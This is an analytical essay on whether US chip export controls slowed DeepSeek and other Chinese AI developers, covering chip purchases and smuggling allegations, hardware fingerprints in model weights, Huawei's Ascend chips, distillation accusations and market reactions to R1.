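- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide.
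- April 2025: The government began requiring licences for the H20, at a possible cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion, according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. It changed course that summer, and Nvidia planned to resume sales.
- December 2025: President Trump allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case licensing to chips with scores below 21,000. Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, stayed off limits.
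- May and June 2026: The government restated that the ban also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Lawyers considered this more a clarification than a new restriction, as Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported.
- 19 November 2026: BIS began to restrict remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over the internet. Chip sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million.

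About 760 H100s have a combined score of 12 million. DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s would have scored 32 million, so a foreign data centre could not easily have rented DeepSeek a cluster that size under the new rule.

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres after the US permitted their sale. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list the chips as approved, not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China,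 according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Even at $20,000 a chip, that is at most 120,000 chips, about a seventh of the number BIS had approved. China's chip shortage in 2026 was therefore partly Beijing's choice.

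### Which chips DeepSeek had

The best-documented chips are the ones DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, could buy legally. High-Flyer had its 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the export controls. The H800s in the V3 cluster were legal to buy until October 2023. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips of the H100's generation consisted of 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have bought the H800s and H20s, four-fifths of the total, legally.

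Nvidia's records support the account of the H800s. The House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted them in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the records, Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the hardware, and in an internal report, Nvidia praised V3 for needing only 2.788 million H800 hours. DeepSeek had published the same number, so the report is not an independent count, but Nvidia's engineers probably knew which of the company's chips they were working with.

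No Chinese company could legally buy the 10,000 H100s, however, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide them, as CSIS noted. CSIS also cited the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's design choices make most sense on chips with slow links. Those choices are good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but they don't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company's data centres.

Smuggled H100s were available. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while the A800 and H800 were good enough, but its industry sources described large operations by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Before inspections, some smugglers copied serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

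The evidence that DeepSeek was a customer is weaker. Singapore arrested three people who had allegedly sold DeepSeek advanced Nvidia chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) repeated other people's reports that the company used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them subject to export controls.

Later allegations concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres in countries that allowed them, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised the report. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched". In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained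 its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government got this information (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

Technical evidence followed in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the weights that DeepSeek and other companies had published. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, and their pattern also depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Faint traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for ones that reproduced the traces.

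DeepSeek's V3 matched the H100's generation, though Unemployment Labs' method can't tell an H800 from an H100. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwells. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best match for each of the six Chinese models identified as Blackwell-made was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. For the smaller V4 model, Unemployment Labs reproduced the pattern on a real Blackwell and ruled out the only alternative it had found, a specially configured AMD chip.

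DeepSeek therefore almost certainly used Blackwells to create V4's starting weights. It probably trained V4 on them too, since it would have had little reason to switch chips partway through. Unemployment Labs estimated that the final run for the large version needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. At its figure of roughly $70,000 per chip, they would have cost $140 million to $175 million.

It is impossible to tell from a model's weights where the chips used to train it were located. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad, a gap that American lawmakers had complained about for years. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and was under investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China. According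 to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of both acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using Blackwells in Thailand.

DeepSeek could have rented its Blackwells the same way, and V4's weights would look identical either way. Only The Information's unnamed sources and the unnamed official place the chips in China. DeepSeek's access to Blackwells is well established, but smuggling remains an allegation.

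### Did scarcity speed DeepSeek up?

Two days after the stock market fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI because they forced DeepSeek's engineers to find ways to train models with less computing power. American engineers had less reason to use chips carefully because they could solve problems by adding more. The paper warned that China would have both efficient methods and abundant computing power once it also made its own leading chips.

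Export controls clearly drove some of DeepSeek's efficiency work, since it wrote its scheduling software to cope with slow links. But its largest saving over Meta's Llama came from using a mixture of experts, which is useful on any chip. CSIS objected that every leading developer was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. RAND added that if a lack of compute produced better research, small start-ups would lead the field. That comparison is a little unfair, because start-ups are also short of money and staff.

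A better test is whether scarcity produced enough efficiency to offset the lost compute. At the growth rates assumed earlier, halving a follower's compute sets it back about four months unless its methods become twice as efficient relative to the leader's. V3's training cost was roughly on the existing trend, so an extra doubling from scarcity is unlikely. DeepSeek also published its methods, so everyone could benefit from them, including competitors without a chip shortage.

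In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was speaking to a Chinese interviewer six months before R1 made the controls a public controversy, so he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. He might still have exaggerated, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for any weakness. But DeepSeek later went to the trouble of getting Blackwell chips for V4, which supports his account.

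In ChinaTalk's translation of the July 2024 interview, Liang said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result because their model designs were weaker and they used data less efficiently. CSIS cites him as saying that the restrictions caused this difference, and attributes it to the H800's slower links. V3's final run doesn't show slower links reducing efficiency either, since DeepSeek got about as many operations from each chip-hour as Meta did from its H100s.

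RAND mainly argued that chip scarcity limits experiments, because a company with more chips can try more ideas and discard the failures. DeepSeek has acknowledged a related limitation. It wrote in its V3.2 paper that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had received less training compute, and that it planned to increase pre-training. V4 is more than twice as large and was apparently trained on Blackwell chips. By DeepSeek's account, it trailed only one closed model in general knowledge, as one would expect if a lack of compute had been the obstacle.

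A shortage of chips can also limit service. DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users after its app became popular in January 2025. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it had run out of capacity. CSIS may be right, but this is weak evidence about the effect of export controls, because a sudden rush of users can overwhelm any company. CSIS itself reports that OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it lacked chips.

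### Does the effect grow with time?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank, argued in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) that people had judged the controls too early. FAI noted that the rules took full effect only in October 2023 and that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. It expected China's stockpiles to age while American companies bought better chips, so a fixed threshold would bar China from a larger share of the world's computing power every year.

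The gap between the chips grew, as FAI expected. In October 2023, the best Nvidia chips that China could not buy were 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the ratio for the newest chips at 23.6, though the export-control threshold had not changed. The US decision to license the H200 lowers the ratio to 3.54, which on paper more than reverses the increase, though few H200s arrived in China.

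The gap between the models did not closely follow the gap between the chips. The lag on Epoch's index rose from about two months for R1 to nine for the preview of V4 Pro, then fell to five for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs traced both V4 and K3 to Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek had its longest lag with its best chips, while Moonshot had a much shorter lag with the same kind. Neither result contradicts FAI, because the number of chips matters as well as the type, but other things clearly affected the lag.

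### Huawei's chips

If Chinese companies could train leading models on Chinese chips, the controls would lose most of their effect. Huawei designs the main alternative, the Ascend series. RAND found it uncompetitive in early 2025, noting that the 2022 Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as good as the original 910, while the leading companies were tripling performance with each generation.

Huawei also depended on foreign factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of the main silicon pieces in Huawei's AI chips, in violation of the controls, according to RAND. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The chief executive of ASML, the only company that makes them, said the ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Huawei's founder was more optimistic, telling President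 Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of over 2,000 Chinese companies would make the country more than 70 percent self-sufficient in chips by 2028.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1, and that the company had failed to complete a training run on them even with Huawei's engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but later evidence fits its account. V4 had Huawei's "full support", and Huawei received the model several weeks before release to prepare its software, yet V4's weights show that DeepSeek started training it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

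Inference is easier than pre-training because it can run on a small group of chips, and if one fails, others can take over its requests. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so slow links and faults are far more disruptive. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

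Feng reported a partial success. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all of its weights. James (2026) also covered the announcement in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The work shows that the chips could handle a very large model, but post-training can be a tiny part of a model's training. For V3, it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip hours.

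DeepSeek's plans go much further:

- Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.
- The company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).
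- In October 2026 Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reported that DeepSeek was influencing the design of Huawei's future chips.
- In early November a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, named the chip and the year.

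According to Huawei's specifications, the Ascend 950 has about half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By those specifications, the planned cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about 40 times the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. The American company xAI had 200,000 H100s in one cluster in early 2025, according to CSIS. If the plan succeeds, DeepSeek will own less than half the computing power that xAI had about two years earlier.

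Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, may have trained a model without Nvidia hardware before DeepSeek. It says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model's weights.

### The missing comparison

Every claim about the effect of the controls compares what happened with what would have happened if China could have bought any chip it wanted, which nobody has observed. Brookings assumed that Chinese engineers would have been less inventive without the controls. CSIS thought it "entirely possible" that China would have been ahead of the United States, because before the controls its leading companies spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones and its researchers published nearly as many highly cited papers as Americans did.

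In the growth model from earlier, China's estimated lag without export controls depends heavily on how much the controls reduced its effective compute. From 2023 to 2025, the lag on Epoch's index averaged seven months. If the controls halved China's effective compute, the lag without them would have been about three months. The two countries would have been level only if the controls had cut that compute to less than a third of what it would otherwise have been. The possibility CSIS raised requires an even larger cut, and nobody has measured how much the controls actually reduced China's compute.

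The effect of the export controls is hard to measure. As CSIS pointed out, Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so any sold to China would mostly have come out of American orders. The controls may therefore have increased American compute as well as reducing China's. But Beijing limited imports of the H200 when China could buy it, so it might have protected Huawei that way even without the controls. Yet it might also have given Huawei less support if Nvidia's chips had been freely available.

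Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't help much in measuring their effect. The rules came into force the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is little earlier record of the current competition. For the first year, Chinese companies could also buy A800s and H800s, which were almost as good as the banned chips.

### Evidence that would separate failure from delay

People who say that the controls failed may mean either that China didn't need the chips or that it got them anyway. Smuggling supports the second claim, because it shows that chips get past the controls, but it undermines the first, because companies would not pay smugglers for chips they didn't need.

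| Observation | If China did not need the chips | If it got them anyway | If the controls slowed it | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for restricted chips | Low | Largely satisfied | High and unsatisfied | High: smuggling networks and foreign rentals |
| Use of Nvidia's newest generation | Rare | Prompt and widespread | Late or limited | Four Chinese companies, from April 2026 |
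| Pre-training on Chinese chips | Routine | Unnecessary | Difficult | DeepSeek reportedly failed in 2025 and plans to try again, Meituan reports a success |
| Lag behind American models | Little affected by chips | Little affected by the rules | Longer when chips are scarcer | Rose after R1, then fell |

The evidence is strongest against the idea that China did not need the restricted chips. DeepSeek's founder complained about the ban, its engineers reportedly could not replace Nvidia's chips for training, and the company then used Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the legal and political risk.

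It is partly true that China got the chips despite export controls. FAI wrote in January 2025 that most Blackwell orders would not be filled until late that year, so DeepSeek was not far behind ordinary buyers when it released a Blackwell-trained model by April 2026. But the newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai that Unemployment Labs could analyze were still trained on chips of the H100's generation. The final training runs on Blackwells also used only an estimated 500 to 3,000 chips each. A final run uses only part of a company's supply, so we can't tell from these estimates how many chips each company had.

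Delay fits the first three rows best, though the lag alone cannot confirm it. The table is consistent with a moderate delay, but also with a large one partly offset by better methods or copying from American models, so the size of the effect is still unknown. V5 could narrow the range. If DeepSeek trains it on Ascend chips in 2027 and it comes as close to the frontier as V4 did, chip controls will have little left to limit except how many chips Huawei can make. Another failed run would show that, after four years of restrictions and heavy Chinese investment, DeepSeek still had no usable substitute for Nvidia chips.

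## Evidence on copying

A company that is short of chips can make up some of the difference by learning from its rivals. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, its competitors learned that training a model to reason at length was possible and worth the money, even though OpenAI had not explained how to do it. A follower can also read published research, distil the leader's model by training on its outputs, hire people who have done the work elsewhere, or steal documents and weights.

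How much work a follower saves depends on how it copies the leader. Stealing the weights would give it the finished model, but if it only sees what the leader's model can do, it still has to do everything except decide what to attempt.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite, on its chat site on 20 November, 69 days later. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Ball (2025) recalled that many observers had thought OpenAI's methods were years ahead of any foreign competitor's.

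An obvious suspicion is that DeepSeek distilled o1, but OpenAI had made this difficult by hiding the model's reasoning steps. Users saw only a summary and the final answer. A model trained on final answers learns little about the reasoning that produced them. DeepSeek could still have used o1's answers to check its own model's work, or found a way to extract some of the hidden steps, as OpenAI later alleged.

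DeepSeek also had enough time to find the method on its own. Ball argued that o1's breakthrough was probably quite simple, a matter of rewarding a good base model for correct answers to hard problems and letting it write at length. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the training method it used for R1, in early 2024, months before o1 came out. The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours in total (under 12 days), which left most of the four months for failed attempts.

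*DeepSeek-R1* describes several failed attempts. DeepSeek first tried its training method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which wrote longer answers as training went on but repeated themselves and got no better at AIME problems. The method began to work only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek also tried grading each reasoning step and using a search technique inspired by the Go program AlphaGo, but gave up on both. A team that had obtained OpenAI's recipe would have had little reason to try these approaches, so the failures are modest evidence of independent work, though DeepSeek is the only source for them.

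Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on 20 January, the same day as R1, and had also used reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) gives Kimi's reported score on AIME as 77.5 percent, against 79.8 percent for R1. The similar results suggest that the method was not very hard to find once o1 had shown it was worth looking for. They are weaker evidence against copying, because both companies could have used o1's answers.

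Hiring and theft explain much less of the interval. DeepSeek's staff had trained almost entirely in China, so few of them could have brought methods from an American employer. In the best-documented theft, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and Mahmood (2026) cites the case as a warning in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. But the documents covered how Google ran its AI data centres, so they are unlikely to have helped anyone reproduce o1. Anyone can download R1, so OpenAI could have checked it for stolen weights, but OpenAI complained only about DeepSeek's use of its outputs.

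The most likely explanation is therefore that DeepSeek learned from o1 what to aim for and achieved it mostly with its own methods and published ones. OpenAI's outputs may have helped, but the dates alone aren't enough to determine how much.

### What a student gains from a teacher

DeepSeek's own experiments give the clearest measure of how much distillation helps. Its researchers took two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. They trained the other on 800,000 examples produced with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved, with R1 for comparison.

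| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's outputs | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test than the copy of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning. It closed 78 percent of the gap between that copy and R1 on AIME, but only 43 percent in science. Distillation also took much less work. The reinforcement learning copy generated more than 5 million answers, at 512 per step, while the distilled model trained on 800,000 existing examples, going through them two or three times.

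A distilled model can also learn one skill without the others. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 percent of the AIME math problems, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it scored 33.8 percent in science, compared with 49.9 percent for GPT-4o, and solved only about half as many programming problems as GPT-4o.

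These results don't prove that DeepSeek copied o1 to build R1. Reinforcement learning worked far better on DeepSeek's largest base model, V3, than on the 32-billion-parameter one. R1-Zero, which was trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, scored 77.9 percent on AIME, higher than any of the distilled models. Distillation matters most to developers whose base models are too weak to learn good reasoning by trial and error.

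University researchers showed that the basic method worked outside DeepSeek. On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small version of the R1-Zero experiment, which Mercer and colleagues describe. The group used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba and only 8,000 problems, with no worked answers from a stronger model. The model's score rose from 16.7 to 33.3 percent on AIME and from 52.4 to 77.2 percent on MATH, a larger collection of problems. The MATH result is more reliable, because a year's AIME competition has only 30 problems and the model went from solving five to solving ten. The model also began to write longer answers and check its own work, as R1-Zero had.

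Alibaba's model may already have absorbed reasoning written by o1 or another American system. DeepSeek tested this possibility with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. On the 2025 problems, which didn't exist when Alibaba trained the model, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to reason without examples from o1. The experiment doesn't show that it can reach R1's level without them, since 22 percent is far below R1's 80 percent.

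By early 2025, a small group could cheaply add some reasoning ability to an existing model, even without training it on another model's outputs. But the group still had to start with a base model that a large company had already paid to train.

### The accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI made the first public accusation on 29 January 2025, when it suggested that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". The White House's AI adviser went further, claiming "substantial evidence". Mercer and colleagues noted in early February that no further analysis or confirmation had followed. In March, Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that OpenAI had still disclosed no evidence publicly. According to them, the claim was that DeepSeek had made a kind of compressed copy of GPT-4o.

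Copying GPT-4o can't explain R1's skill at mathematics. GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the AIME problems, V3 solved 39.2 percent, and R1 solved 79.8 percent. GPT-4o's answers could have helped with other abilities, such as general knowledge and following instructions. Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, because V3 often claimed to be an OpenAI model. This is evidence that V3 had learned from text written by ChatGPT, but such text was common on the web by 2024, and V3 would probably have made the same mistake whether DeepSeek collected it on purpose or by accident.

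In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. The committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had used material unlawfully obtained from American models. The Democratic members' announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said only that this was likely. According to Mahmood, the report called it "highly likely".

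The main evidence came from DeepSeek's competitors. CyberScoop reported that American industry leaders had told the committee about dozens of accounts that DeepSeek employees allegedly bought to copy American models. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review found that DeepSeek employees had gotten past OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning outputs. This allegation is more relevant to R1 than the claim about GPT-4o, because it would mean that hiding o1's reasoning steps had not fully protected them. But OpenAI did not publish the review, so outsiders can't tell how many outputs DeepSeek obtained, or whether it had them in time for R1.

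OpenAI repeated its accusation in a February 2026 memo to the committee, alleging that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). Mahmood adds that, according to OpenAI, those copying its models had also begun using them to filter training data and replace human feedback.

Anthropic gave the first detailed figures later that month. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

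Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. These are reasonable grounds for identifying a customer, but Anthropic did not publish the records. It also had an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and argued that the findings strengthened the case for export controls.

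DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could still have been useful. In some of them, Claude graded answers, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers to train a model that judged helpfulness for R1, so 150,000 exchanges is a substantial amount for that kind of work. Pre-training takes far more data. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the exchanges would contain 1.5 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3.

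In April 2026 the White House made a similar accusation of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cyber security agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory that named the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the American models each company had used and dated DeepSeek's campaigns from late 2024, which would overlap with the development of R1.

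Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". The agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

A joint statement by three agencies carries more weight than a complaint from one competitor, but the agencies may have relied on the same companies' records, so it is not entirely independent confirmation. By late 2026 there was good reason to believe that several Chinese companies had trained on American models' outputs on a large scale. The evidence that DeepSeek did so for R1 was much weaker.

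### How much the copying helped

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved a model. That would require training the same model with and without the copied material, as DeepSeek did with R1's outputs, and no accuser has published such a test. In October 2026 Taboga still described the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved. Mahmood, a strong critic of the Chinese companies, concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has sped them up.

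Mahmood nevertheless argues that the steady gap of a few months between Chinese and American models is a sign of copying, because independent work would be unlikely to produce it. But the growth model described earlier produces a constant lag without any distillation. The gap was also not very steady, since DeepSeek's lag grew for more than a year after R1, while its accusers said copying was intensifying. Copying may have kept the gap from growing further, but it did not let DeepSeek keep pace.

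The federal agencies also cited distillation in criticizing the $5.6 million figure for V3, which they said left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained by copying. Buying the outputs would have added little to that figure. If DeepSeek had bought 800,000 answers from o1, as many examples as it used to finish R1, it would have paid about 4 percent of V3's published cost. This assumes 5,000 tokens per answer at OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens, for a total of $240,000. OpenAI's spending on developing a model that could write those answers would be the more important omission. The agencies estimated that the capabilities all six companies extracted were worth billions of dollars.

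A commentary in Just Security concluded from the February 2026 disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of the data, but V3's largest saving over Meta's Llama came from its mixture-of-experts design, which copied text could not provide. Osmonbekov's article quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who also credits Chinese laboratories with more efficient ways of computing attention. The companies could have engineered their models well and also made heavy use of their competitors' outputs.

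### DeepSeek's reply

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers answered the accusation during peer review of their *Nature* paper, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

Huan Sun of Ohio State University called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 persuaded him that its training method was probably good enough without them. The replications make DeepSeek's account plausible, but proving it would require the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

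The reply was also narrower than the later accusations. A company could truthfully deny copying OpenAI's reasoning examples and still have used an American model to grade answers or filter data. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's paper to support the claim that the company probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand training samples. The paper describes a few thousand examples, but DeepSeek made them from R1-Zero's answers.

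The answers from OpenAI's models in V3's web data may also have helped R1 indirectly. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out, such text may have made the base model better at guessing, and reinforcement learning needs some right guesses to reinforce. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

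1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15 percent

With a 15.6 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, which was V3's average on AIME before reinforcement learning, a model has a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A modest improvement in the base model therefore gives reinforcement learning many more correct answers to reinforce. R1 could have benefited this way even if DeepSeek never asked an OpenAI model for reasoning examples.

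### Why imitation falls short of the leader

A model trained only to imitate a teacher learns to continue from the teacher's earlier steps, but when it works alone, it has to continue from its own. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it may reach a situation that none of its examples covered, and it has not learned how to recover.

Small errors then add up over a long task. Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step. Its chance of leaving the path at some point in a 10-step task is about 10 percent. For a 100-step task it is

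1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If the student never recovers, it spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps off the path. If it has a 50 percent chance of recovering at each later step, the average falls to about two. Learning to recover therefore matters far more than on a short task.

The calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Many problems have several good solutions, so leaving the teacher's path is not always a mistake. A student can also learn to recover from some mistakes by imitating a teacher that corrects its own, as R1 does. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests. If every token carried a 1 percent chance of irreversible failure, a student that wrote at similar length would almost never solve anything, yet the 32-billion-parameter student solved most of the AIME problems. The argument applies better to long practical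 tasks, where an early mistake changes everything that follows. It fits the weaker results of Chinese models on such tasks, though heavy preparation for public tests could also explain some of that weakness.

Reinforcement learning helps because the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. DeepSeek expected that adding it would have substantially improved the distilled models. It also wrote that going beyond existing levels of intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower can get a good start by copying and then improve on its own, but the second stage requires the compute and skilled staff that copying was supposed to save.

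A follower that depends on the leader's outputs also has to wait for them. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, but it could not have copied the model before the release. If leading companies keep their best models private for longer, followers that rely on distillation will fall further behind.

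The evidence on copying therefore supports the fast-follower account on speed. Copying can spread a new skill in weeks and at low cost, at least to companies that already have a good base model. But a follower can't pass the leader by imitating its answers. Using the leader's model as a grader limits the follower less, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, though the follower's own model still has to produce that answer.

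## What markets and users did

Share prices, sales and usage figures give some evidence of whether a company that matches a leader's model also wins the leader's customers, which test scores can't show. Of the three, share prices are the easiest to read too much into.

### How share prices reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Shares in the chipmakers Broadcom and Marvell fell 17.4 and 19.1 percent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss for chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion.

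New models don't usually have this effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 release dates and finds that the shares most exposed to AI did better, on average, than the least exposed in the surrounding days.

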